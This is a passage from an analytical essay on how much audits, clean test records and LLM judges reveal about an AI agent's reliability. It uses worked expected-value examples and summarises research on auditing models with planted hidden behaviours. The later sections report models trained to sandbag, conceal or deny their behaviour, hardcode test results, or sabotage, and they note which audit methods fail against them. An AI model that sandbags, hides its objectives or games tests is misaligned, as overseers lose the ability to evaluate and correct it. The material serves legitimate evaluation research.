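If the tester lowers the pass mark from 90 to 85, perhaps after complaints that too many good agents fail, the false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 5%, and the director gains 1.2 on average. But the share of untrustworthy agents that pass rises from 10% to 20%, and she loses 1.8 on average as a result.

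A tester who always holds false alarms to 5% ignores these losses. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained in 1961 that statisticians treated the numbers .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe" while only nominally considering the consequences. The right mark also differs between principals. If the director stood to lose 45 instead of 90 from an untrustworthy agent, she would need a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, and 85 would be the better mark. If the tester publishes the score itself, each principal can apply her own mark.

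A single pass mark is right only if a higher score is always stronger evidence of trustworthiness. If perfect scores came mostly from agents that had seen the answers, the director should accept a score of 93 and reject one of 100.

### When one audit is better for everyone

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, defines a strict sense in which one audit can be better than another whatever the stakes. He calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone using the first can achieve any expected losses achievable with the second.

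For audits with two results, his condition is easy to check. Audit A is more informative than audit B if, from a 50% prior, a pass on A leads to at least as high a posterior as a pass on B, and a fail on A leads to at least as low a posterior as a fail on B. With a pass mark of 85, the director's audit moves a 50% prior to 83% after a pass and 6% after a fail. With a mark of 90, it moves the prior to 89% and 18%. Raising the mark makes a pass stronger evidence and a fail weaker evidence, so neither version is better for everyone. At a prior of 80%, the stricter mark is worth more (4.6 against 4.0). At a prior of 95%, the lenient mark is worth more (3.1 against 2.2), because this director would delegate without an audit and would lose more from false alarms.

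Other pairs of audits do have a clear winner. The audit at mark 85 is better than a rival with a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 4% for every principal, including those who care mainly about false alarms. The rival raises fewer false alarms, but it takes a 50% prior only to 62% after a pass and 9% after a fail. A principal with the audit at mark 85 could ignore half of its fails at random, which would give her the same 40% catch rate as the rival with a false-alarm rate of only 2.5%.

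### A second audit

Suppose the director can buy a second audit with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. An untrustworthy agent then passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and a trustworthy one with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. If she delegates only after two passes, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.9025 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.04 × 90 = 6.5, which is 2.5 more than the expected value of 4 with one audit.

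She can save money by ordering the second audit only if the agent passes the first. If the agent fails, she is 20% confident that it is trustworthy, and another audit of this kind is worth nothing. If it passes, she is 95% confident, and the second audit is worth about 3.1.

More independent audits bring her closer to the limit of 8, but in uneven steps. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 and a fail one of 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625. She can multiply the ratios and compare the product with 2.25:

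| Independent audits | Best rule for delegating | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It passes | 4.0 |
| 2 | Both pass | 6.5 |
| 3 | All three pass | 6.7 |
| 4 | At least three pass | 7.4 |

The third audit adds little, because she must still reject an agent that fails any of the three. With four audits, she can accept an agent that fails only one, including many of the trustworthy agents she would otherwise reject because of false alarms.

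Audits that are worthless alone can be valuable together, so a director who judges each one separately may reject a useful pair. One audit with a catch rate of 50% could not change the director's decision. But an untrustworthy agent passes two such independent audits only a quarter of the time, and together they are worth 0.8 × 0.9025 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 90 = 2.7. Howard's bidding example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Knowing both numbers is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, 1/96 and 27/96.

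All of these gains depend on the two audits making their mistakes independently. If the second audit makes its mistakes on exactly the same agents as the first, it always gives the same verdict and adds nothing. This could happen if two testing firms use the same set of trial invoices. Howard and Matheson reprint Howard's remark that a source may be imperfect because of chance or because of "incompetence or mendacity or both". For a single audit, the cause makes no difference, provided the catch rate allows for it. It matters when the director repeats the audit, because an incompetent or dishonest tester is likely to repeat the same mistake, while bad luck may not recur.

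Most pairs of audits are somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of untrustworthy agents have a fault that no audit of this kind can detect, and each audit independently catches eight-ninths of the rest. Each audit still catches 80% of untrustworthy agents, but the share that pass both is now 11%, up from 4%, and the two audits together are worth 5.2, down from 6.5. More audits of this kind will not catch the undetectable agents, who cause the director an average loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 90 = 1.8. As long as she delegates to agents with good records, the total value of the audits cannot exceed 6.2.

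In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found the same kind of ceiling for numerical estimates. When the errors of several sources are positively correlated, they are only as informative as a smaller number of independent sources, and the value of adding another can fall very quickly. For example, if all the errors have the same spread and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates is about as good as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and averaging more is never better than averaging two independent ones.

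A director choosing a second audit should therefore look for one with different weaknesses, even if it is less accurate. An independent audit with a catch rate of only 50% would raise the total value from 4 to 5.4, while an exact repeat of the better audit would leave it at 4.

### When the catch rate is uncertain

So far the director has known the catch rate. Suppose instead that she thinks it is equally likely to be 60% or 100%. An untrustworthy agent then passes with probability 40% or 0%, which averages 20%, the figure she has been using. Her posterior after a pass is therefore still 95%, and the audit is still worth 4. For one audit and one decision she needs only the average catch rate, because the value of delegating after a pass changes in direct proportion to the catch rate.

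Wang (2022) extends Blackwell's comparison to experiments whose own accuracy is uncertain, and averages have a similar role in this general result. One such experiment is better than another for every decision maker only if its average version is more informative under every belief she might hold about what determines the accuracy.

When she repeats the audit, the average catch rate is no longer enough. The two audits are independent at any given catch rate, so if the rate is 60%, an untrustworthy agent passes both with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the rate is 100%, it never passes. The average is 8%, twice the 4% she would get by squaring the average 20% chance of passing once. Passing both audits is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness, and the two together are worth 5.8, down from 6.5. An untrustworthy agent that has passed once must have faced an audit with a 60% catch rate,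 so it will pass again with probability 40%. In general, the probability of passing twice exceeds the square of the average probability of passing once by the variance of the catch rate, which measures how widely the rate might vary.

Even a small chance that an audit does not work at all limits how much confidence its results can justify. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true* that a low probability of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach, and that further agreement between pieces of evidence can reduce confidence. Their examples come from archaeology, legal evidence and the tests for prime numbers that cryptography relies on. They find that some analyses of these tests understate the rate of missed errors by a factor of up to 2^80.

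The director's figures show how this can happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a broken scoring script passes every agent, and that otherwise each run of the audit errs independently at the usual rates. Her confidence after an unbroken series of passes would be:

| Passes in a row | Confidence that the agent is trustworthy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% |
| 5 | 99.7% |
| 20 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 86.4% |

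A working audit would fail even a trustworthy agent about five times in 100 runs. If the agent passes all 100, the more likely explanation is a broken audit script. She then learns little about the agent from the passes, and her confidence that it is trustworthy falls back towards the 80% she started with. She should therefore do the work herself after 100 passes, although she would have delegated it after one.

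She could also pay someone to measure the catch rate, for example by auditing agents with known faults. For a single audit, this measurement is worth something only if the catch rate might be below the break-even of 57.8%. If the rate is either 60% or 100%, she will act on a pass in both cases, so she should pay nothing to learn which it is. If it is equally likely to be 50% or 100%, the audit is worth 3.1 to her without the measurement. If she could learn the rate first, she would ignore a pass at 50% and act on one at 100%, which would be worth 3.8 on average. The measurement is then worth up to 0.7.

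## What do test results show about an agent's failure rate?

The director's test report shows that the agent made 79 of 80 payments correctly, but it doesn't include a pass or fail verdict. She can use the 80 payments as a sample to estimate the agent's failure rate, which must be below 10% for delegation to be worthwhile. The simplest case to start with is an agent with no failures in testing.

### A clean record

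Suppose an agent fails on a share f of its tasks, and each run is independent of the others. It then completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. An agent with a 10% failure rate gets through 20 runs cleanly about 12% of the time, so 20 clean runs are not enough to rule such an agent out. By the usual convention, a tester rules out every failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

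1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes 20 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 13.9%. After 300 clean runs, the bound falls to 1%. For more than about 30 clean runs, it is close to 3/n, where n is the number of runs. This approximation is called the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to sets of harmful requests that testers use to see whether a model refuses. AdvBench, a widely cited set, has 520 requests, so refusing all of them is consistent with a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.57%. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which lowers the bound to 0.14%. A model that answers one harmful request in 1,000 would refuse every AdvBench request 59% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about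 30,000.

Whether an agent near the limit passes a test that allows no failures is also a matter of luck. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robot skill had to succeed in at least 95 of 100 trial episodes and have no safety aborts. Twelve attempts to produce a skill reached 95 successes, but five of them failed the exam only because of one to four aborts. A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without an abort. When the researchers reran four borderline skills on 300 new layouts, two of the original verdicts held up, and one skill had probably failed through bad luck. The fourth was too close to the limit for a zero-abort rule to settle. The paper puts the upper bound on the abort rate after 100 episodes without an abort at 3.6%, compared with 3% from the formula above, because the paper uses a two-sided interval that leaves 2.5% on each side.

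### Nine clean runs or 29

A director who decides by expected value needs the expected failure rate given the test results, and she needs a prior to calculate it. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With that prior, Bayes' rule gives an expected failure rate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, or (k + 1)/(n + 2) if k of the n runs failed.

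| Clean runs | Expected failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.1% | 28.3% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 13.9% |
| 29 | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| 80 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.003% | 0.01% |

With a limit of 10%, this director delegates after nine clean runs, while a director who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% waits for 29.

The expected-value director delegates when she expects the agent to bring her a gain on average. After nine clean runs, the uniform prior still leaves a 35% chance that the failure rate is above 10%, but she delegates because the gains if the rate is low outweigh the losses if it is high. If she gains 10 from each success and loses 90 from each failure, an expected failure rate of 1/11 gives her an average gain of 10 − 100/11, or about 0.9 per task. The director who waits for 29 clean runs wants at most a 5% chance that an agent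 with a failure rate above 10% would pass her test. Her rule makes sense if she has to assure a regulator or an insurer that the rate is below 10%, or if losses grow faster than the failure rate. Otherwise her gains and losses give her no particular reason to require 95% confidence, and she forgoes a profitable arrangement for 20 runs. Those runs may still be worth doing if they are cheap tests, just as any audit can be worth its price.

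The probability that the agent's failure rate is below the upper bound depends on the prior, so it can differ from the bound's 95% confidence level. With a uniform prior the two are nearly equal, and 28 runs without a failure are enough for a 95% probability that the rate is below 10%.

The uniform prior is rather pessimistic, since it starts from an expected failure rate of 50%. It is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. A director who knows similar agents well might start as if she had seen one failure in 20 runs, and would delegate at once. After 300 clean runs, her expected failure rate would be 1/320, close to the 1/302 she would have reached from a uniform prior.

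The real report had one failure in 80 trial payments, which gives an expected failure rate of 2/82, or 2.4%, and an upper bound of 5.8%. Both are under 10%, so both directors would delegate, provided the trial payments are a fair sample of the payments the agent will make.

### When the sample misleads

Testers often write many tasks from a few templates, and an agent that handles one invoice correctly will probably handle a near-copy correctly. Kaur describes a standard adjustment that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten tasks per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 clean runs count as about 158 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur notes that this is a rough approximation. If all ten tasks from a template always give the same result,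 the 300 runs count as 30, and the bound is 9.5%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a very slight correlation can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

A measured failure rate also depends on what counts as one run. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that users receive individual responses, while the published figures give a rate per prompt, and that the rate per response can't be calculated from them. Similarly, an expert who sends an agent 100 probes, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial.

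A clean test record is evidence only about the kind of task tested. Suppose the director's agent made 300 correct payments, all to regular suppliers, while a fifth of her real bills come from new suppliers. The record shows that the agent fails on at most 1% of regular bills, but it could still fail on every bill from a new supplier, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 20.8%. Kaur compared prompts from two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. An agent that can tell it is being tested may also behave better than it would at work.

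Some failures happen only when something rare triggers them. Suppose the agent pays any invoice that contains a certain odd phrase, and one real invoice in 10,000 contains it by accident. A random sample of 300 invoices will miss the phrase 97% of the time. The upper bound of 1% is then correct, since the true rate is 0.01%. But once a fraudster discovers the phrase, he can put it in every invoice he sends. This raises the failure rate, because the rate depends on the mix of invoices as well as on the agent.

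An update to the agent raises a similar problem. Suppose the vendor replaces the agent after 300 clean runs. The director is 90% sure that the new version is no worse, but has no idea how bad it could be otherwise. If it could always fail, the expected failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 0.33% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.3%, which is over her limit. But an agent that always fails is easy to detect. After five clean runs of the new version, the highest expected failure rate consistent with her beliefs is about 1%. She should therefore test the new version, but she does not have to repeat all 300 runs.

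### Failures too rare to test for

A limit of 10% is lenient. If the loss were 9,999 times the gain, the limit would be one failure in 10,000 tasks, and testing alone might be too slow to show that the agent meets it. Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem decades ago with civil aircraft systems, which had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that if observers start with no particular opinion and watch a program run for some period without failing, they should give it an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, they would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, which is more than 110,000 years.

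Assuming a uniform prior on its failure rate, an agent with n clean runs has an even chance of completing the next n + 1 tasks without failure. After 300 clean runs, the chance that it will handle the next 5,000 invoices without failure is 301/5,301, or about 6%.

Fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on, because testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose developers corrected faults as they appeared. Total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. A fix may also introduce a new fault worse than the one it removes.

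Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone confident of extremely high reliability after a feasible amount of testing must have been nearly as confident beforehand. An observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing only if they more or less believed it already. That belief needs its own evidence, such as the program's design or long use of similar products, and they found that this evidence usually supported only modest claims.

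Readers sometimes thought the paper set a fixed limit on how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply that they never proposed a fixed limit, and that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical. The main doubt could then be less about the length of the test than about whether the test equipment worked and whether the "oracle", the procedure that decides if each result is right, could be trusted.

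### Using only the beliefs one can defend

Few people really hold a uniform prior, though it is convenient, and when failures are rare, a prior chosen for convenience can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference instead considers every prior consistent with the beliefs the assessor can justify, and reports the least favourable result (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out such worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

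For example, suppose the director is 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1% and has no other opinion about it. After 300 clean runs, the least favourable prior consistent with that belief gives an expected failure rate of just over 1%. More clean runs will never bring it below 1%, because the prior can put the whole 80% on a rate of exactly 1%.

If she can also defend a 50% probability that the agent never fails on this kind of task, the worst-case expected failure rate after 300 clean runs falls to about 0.08%, because a flawed agent would seldom match the clean record that a flawless one always produces. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that evidence of good engineering practice is evidence that a system is free of faults, and does not directly support any particular failure rate above zero. Proof or inspection might justify the 50% for a payment rule in ordinary code, but it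 is harder to see what would justify it for a language model that reads free text from strangers.

### Harm that takes several steps

Some of the worst things an agent could do, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, require several steps in a row. Testers may divide such a task into milestones, start the agent just before each one, and see whether it gets through. It is reassuring if the agent fails every time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strength of this result depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

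In one analysis, an agent fails all ten of its attempts at each of a task's four milestones. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, these 40 results support 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts. For example, an agent that diverts money by registering a false supplier might keep that registration while it repeatedly tries to get an invoice approved.

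These figures also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test does not check this. If a hidden condition, such as a leaked password, makes every step succeed, the chance of completing the task is the chance that the condition holds, which can be far higher than the product of the steps' separate chances of success.

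Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of the bad behaviour on each test query, then uses the queries with the highest probabilities to forecast the risk over a much larger number. This gets more information from each query than counting failures does, and could give forecasts for billions of queries, too many to test beforehand. But the forecast is reliable only if the trend continues beyond the data and the test queries resemble future ones, so it won't account for types of query that the test left out.

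### When the judge makes mistakes

All of these calculations assume that someone knows which runs failed. A firm with thousands of transcripts, the records of what the agent did, may have a language model label them, and this judge will miss some failures and flag some good work. Let r be the true failure rate, c the judge's catch rate and a its false-alarm rate. The share of transcripts that the judge flags is, on average,

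q = rc + (1 − r)a.

The first term is the failures it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for r gives

r = (q − a)/(c − a).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Suppose the judge flags 3% of transcripts, with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The corrected failure rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. Of 1,000 transcripts, about 13 are real failures. The judge catches ten of them, misses three, and also flags 20 good transcripts, so two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

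The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 0% |

If the false-alarm rate is 3%, false alarms account for every flag. A principal who accepts a failure rate of at most 2% should delegate if the false-alarm rate is 2% and refuse if it is 1%. She therefore needs a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, which takes many labeled transcripts. Suppose the judge flagged four of 200 transcripts that people had checked and found to be good. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the agent's corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to about 3%.

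Without correction, the share this judge flags is higher than the true failure rate when that rate is below 9.1% and lower when it is above, so good agents look worse than they are and bad ones look better.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to language models that grade answers. Their confidence interval allows for chance in both the transcripts under test and the calibration set, a smaller set that people have labelled to measure the judge's error rates. If the judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, and the raw score is 30%, they need about 200 calibration examples to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, however many answers the judge grades. They also show how to divide the labels between correct and incorrect answers to get the narrowest interval.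 When failures are rare, most of the labels should go to good work, because false alarms occur when the judge wrongly rejects it.

Papers on model judges usually call a correct answer "positive", so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, or one minus the false-alarm rate, and their "specificity" is the catch rate. In the example, the judge accepts 97% of transcripts, and the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a true success rate of 98.7%. If sensitivity and specificity are swapped, the formula gives 122%, which is impossible.

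### Are the judge's labels worth using?

In another method, prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of transcripts, and the tester measures how far the judge's flags overstate the failure rate in that sample. Suppose the judge flags 3.2% of the sample and people find failures in 1.4%. The judge overstates the rate by 1.8 points, so if it flags 3% of the remaining transcripts, the estimate for them is 1.2%. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts the weight on the judge's labels, which falls to almost zero if they are uninformative.

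Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels under their assumptions. Their formulas can be applied to the example, with 1,000 transcripts that only the judge has labelled and 250 that people have labelled too. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimate:

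| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.4 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1.1 |
| The 250 human labels alone | 0.7 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.6 |

The true rate is 1.3%, so all four methods leave a wide margin. Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than the one that ignores it. When failures are this rare, the judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct detections remove, and 1,000 extra labels from the judge help little even with the best weight.

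Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased when the calibration set has a different mix of good and bad work from the test, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that situation. A firm could therefore calibrate a judge on a set with many deliberate failures and still use the Rogan-Gladen correction on an agent that rarely fails. This works only if the judge detects deliberate failures at the same rate as real ones.

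### Comparing two agents with one judge

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen correction, c − a, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad work equally often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, treats a low J as a warning sign because the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J². If the catch rate in the example fell from 80% to 41%, J would halve to 0.39, and an error in the share of flags or in the false-alarm rate would have twice the effect on the result.

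However, J alone is not enough to choose a judge when failures are rare. A judge with a catch rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has the same J of 0.78 as the judge in the example. With the same numbers of labels, its standard error would be 3.6 points instead of 1.4 because it raises many more false alarms.

Fiedler's main concern is that people measure a judge's error rates on one model and use them to correct the scores of another. Suppose two invoice agents both fail on 1.3% of tasks, but the second writes long explanations that raise the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%. The judge flags 4% of the second agent's transcripts. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on the first agent gives a failure rate of 2.5%, nearly twice the true rate. A larger test would only make the director more confident in the false conclusion that the second agent is worse.

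Fiedler found a more serious error in real data. He compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, using two larger models as judges. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at grading its answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Correcting both models' scores with a shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The raw scores were less wrong, putting Gemma about 12 points behind.

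Calibrating each model separately removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals then ran from roughly 60 points behind to 35 or more points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 14 points.

The values of J were a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where they were between 0.40 and 0.67 and the differences between the two models were small enough to be due to chance. The models' true accuracies in mathematics were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared calibration put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with the other, and both intervals again excluded zero. A director choosing between two agents with similar records should therefore have people label a sample of each agent's work, even if the judge seems to treat them alike.

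## How accurate are audits of AI systems?

The director's audit has an invented catch rate of 80% and an invented false-alarm rate of 5%. To measure these rates for a real audit, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They therefore train a fault into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and calculate the catch rate from how often the auditors find it. To measure the false-alarm rate, they also need to give the auditors clean models without saying which ones are clean. Researchers call models with planted faults "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

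### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model released in 2024. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are easy to notice, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain conversations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that display it or on documents that describe it. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to train the model not to admit the behaviour when asked, making one model for each combination of behaviour and methods.

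The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned a model at length and then submitted up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if another model judged that any guess captured that behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. With this tool, a helper model writes the openings of many different texts, the model under audit continues them outside the usual chat format, and the agent reads the results. The tool did best, with a success rate of 86.6%, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the milder training against confession. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from conversations and had received the stronger training.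 The agent's success rate on these models averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did not help consistently. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by more than three points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sometimes the agent failed to use good evidence. For example, one planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. A tool showed the agent internal features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its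 success rate fell to 22.3%.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a newer add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. It scored 59% on AuditBench, against 53% for the next-best tool in the same comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool after correcting a flaw in some of their models, so the adapters' real lead may be much smaller than six points.

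The director can set these results against her break-even catch rate of 57.8%, below which an audit is worth nothing to her. The table assumes her 5% false-alarm rate throughout:

| Audit | Catch rate | Value to the director |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 0 |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 0.04 |
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 5.2 |
| Average of all tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 0 |

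This is only an illustration, since few of the 14 behaviours have much to do with paying invoices. The 58.0% is also much less precise than 896 runs would suggest, because each behaviour accounts for 64 of the runs and some behaviours are much easier to find than others. With ordinary chat, the agent found a bias towards animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If all 896 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 55% to 61%. If all runs on the same behaviour had the same result, the 896 runs would count as only 14, and the interval would be 32% to 84%. The true interval is somewhere between the two, so this result doesn't show whether the best tool is above the director's break-even rate.

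### Auditors who expect to find something

AuditBench provides no false-alarm rate. Its auditing agent is told that someone has planted a behaviour in the model, and to keep searching even if it thinks it has found the answer, so it would presumably submit guesses about a clean model too. A director who rejected every agent with at least one guess against it would then reject nearly all of them, good and bad.

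She would need someone to test each guess before acting on it. Sheshadri and colleagues consider it easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but hard to think of the right one, so testing might remove most false alarms. But it would add to the cost and could reject some correct guesses.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a model's answers to 50 probing questions and either described a hidden behaviour or reported none. When the model was ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, with no hidden behaviour planted, the false-alarm rate depended on the model's instructions. The auditor reported a hidden behaviour in 47% and 51% of trials under two milder sets of instructions, and in 92% under a set that forbade the model to deny having a goal. Under that last set, the model usually invented a goal, such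 as keeping users engaged for as long as possible.

The same pressure helped to expose faulty models. Using 20 answers given under the strict instructions, the auditor identified at least the topic of the planted behaviour in 80% of trials with one group of AuditBench models. A tester who reported only this figure would make the audit look good by leaving out its false alarms. If the director treated every reported behaviour as a fail, a false-alarm rate of 92% would raise the catch rate she needs to break even from 57.8% to 96.4%, and even a rate of 47% would raise it to 76.4%.

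### Games with human auditors

In an auditing game, one team prepares the models and another investigates them without knowing what the first team did. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in AI training would reward, even when it knew users would not want this. Three of four teams discovered the objective. The game included no model without a planted fault, and all four teams examined the same model, so the result concerns a single fault.

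In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors received three benign models and two that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests to hide an ability. The auditors had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them. They caught one sandbagger but misclassified the other four models, flagging all three benign ones and declaring the other sandbagger the only model fit to deploy. Some of the benign models looked suspicious because they had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives.

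In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. They caught the sandbagger they had previously cleared, but were no longer confident about the one they had caught. They still flagged two benign models, so they judged two of the five models correctly. Later analysis suggested that with more time they could have caught both sandbaggers. Training on a single correct answer to a test question always restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test. Because this training sometimes improved benign models too, it is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it was there.

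Auditors did much better against models that did not hide their behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones.

| Test | Faulty models caught | Clean models flagged |
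|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One model, found by 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

These samples are too small to give useful rates, and Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate any from theirs. Catching one of two faulty models is consistent with a catch rate from 1% to 99%. Catching three of three is consistent with a rate as low as 37%, by the same 95% standard that gave the upper bounds on failure rates. Two clean models without a false alarm are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. To show that the false-alarm rate is no higher than the director's 5%, auditors would have to examine 59 clean models without flagging any.

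### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A catch rate for planted faults applies to the director's own agent only if natural faults are about as easy to find. Planting a fault can change a model in other ways that affect the audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two models that show the same planted behaviour equally often, but one chats normally while the other repeats itself in reply to everyday questions.

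Such damage can make an audit tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues took 80 models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The new versions wrote and reasoned more like ordinary models. A tool that reads a model's intermediate predictions tended to improve most at recovering the rule where general ability improved most. Planting a fault can also make an audit too easy, because narrow training may leave traces in a model's internal activity that reveal the fault. Because the bias can go in either direction, the director can't correct for it by simply lowering the published catch rate.

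AuditBench has examples of both problems. Because of an error in the training data, some of its models would finish a reply and then write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in a fifth of the transcripts they scanned, then retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The 86.6% success rate may also overstate how well the best tool works. The tool works by having models continue documents, and these models had learned their behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. An invoice agent that had learned an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training would have no such documents to reproduce.

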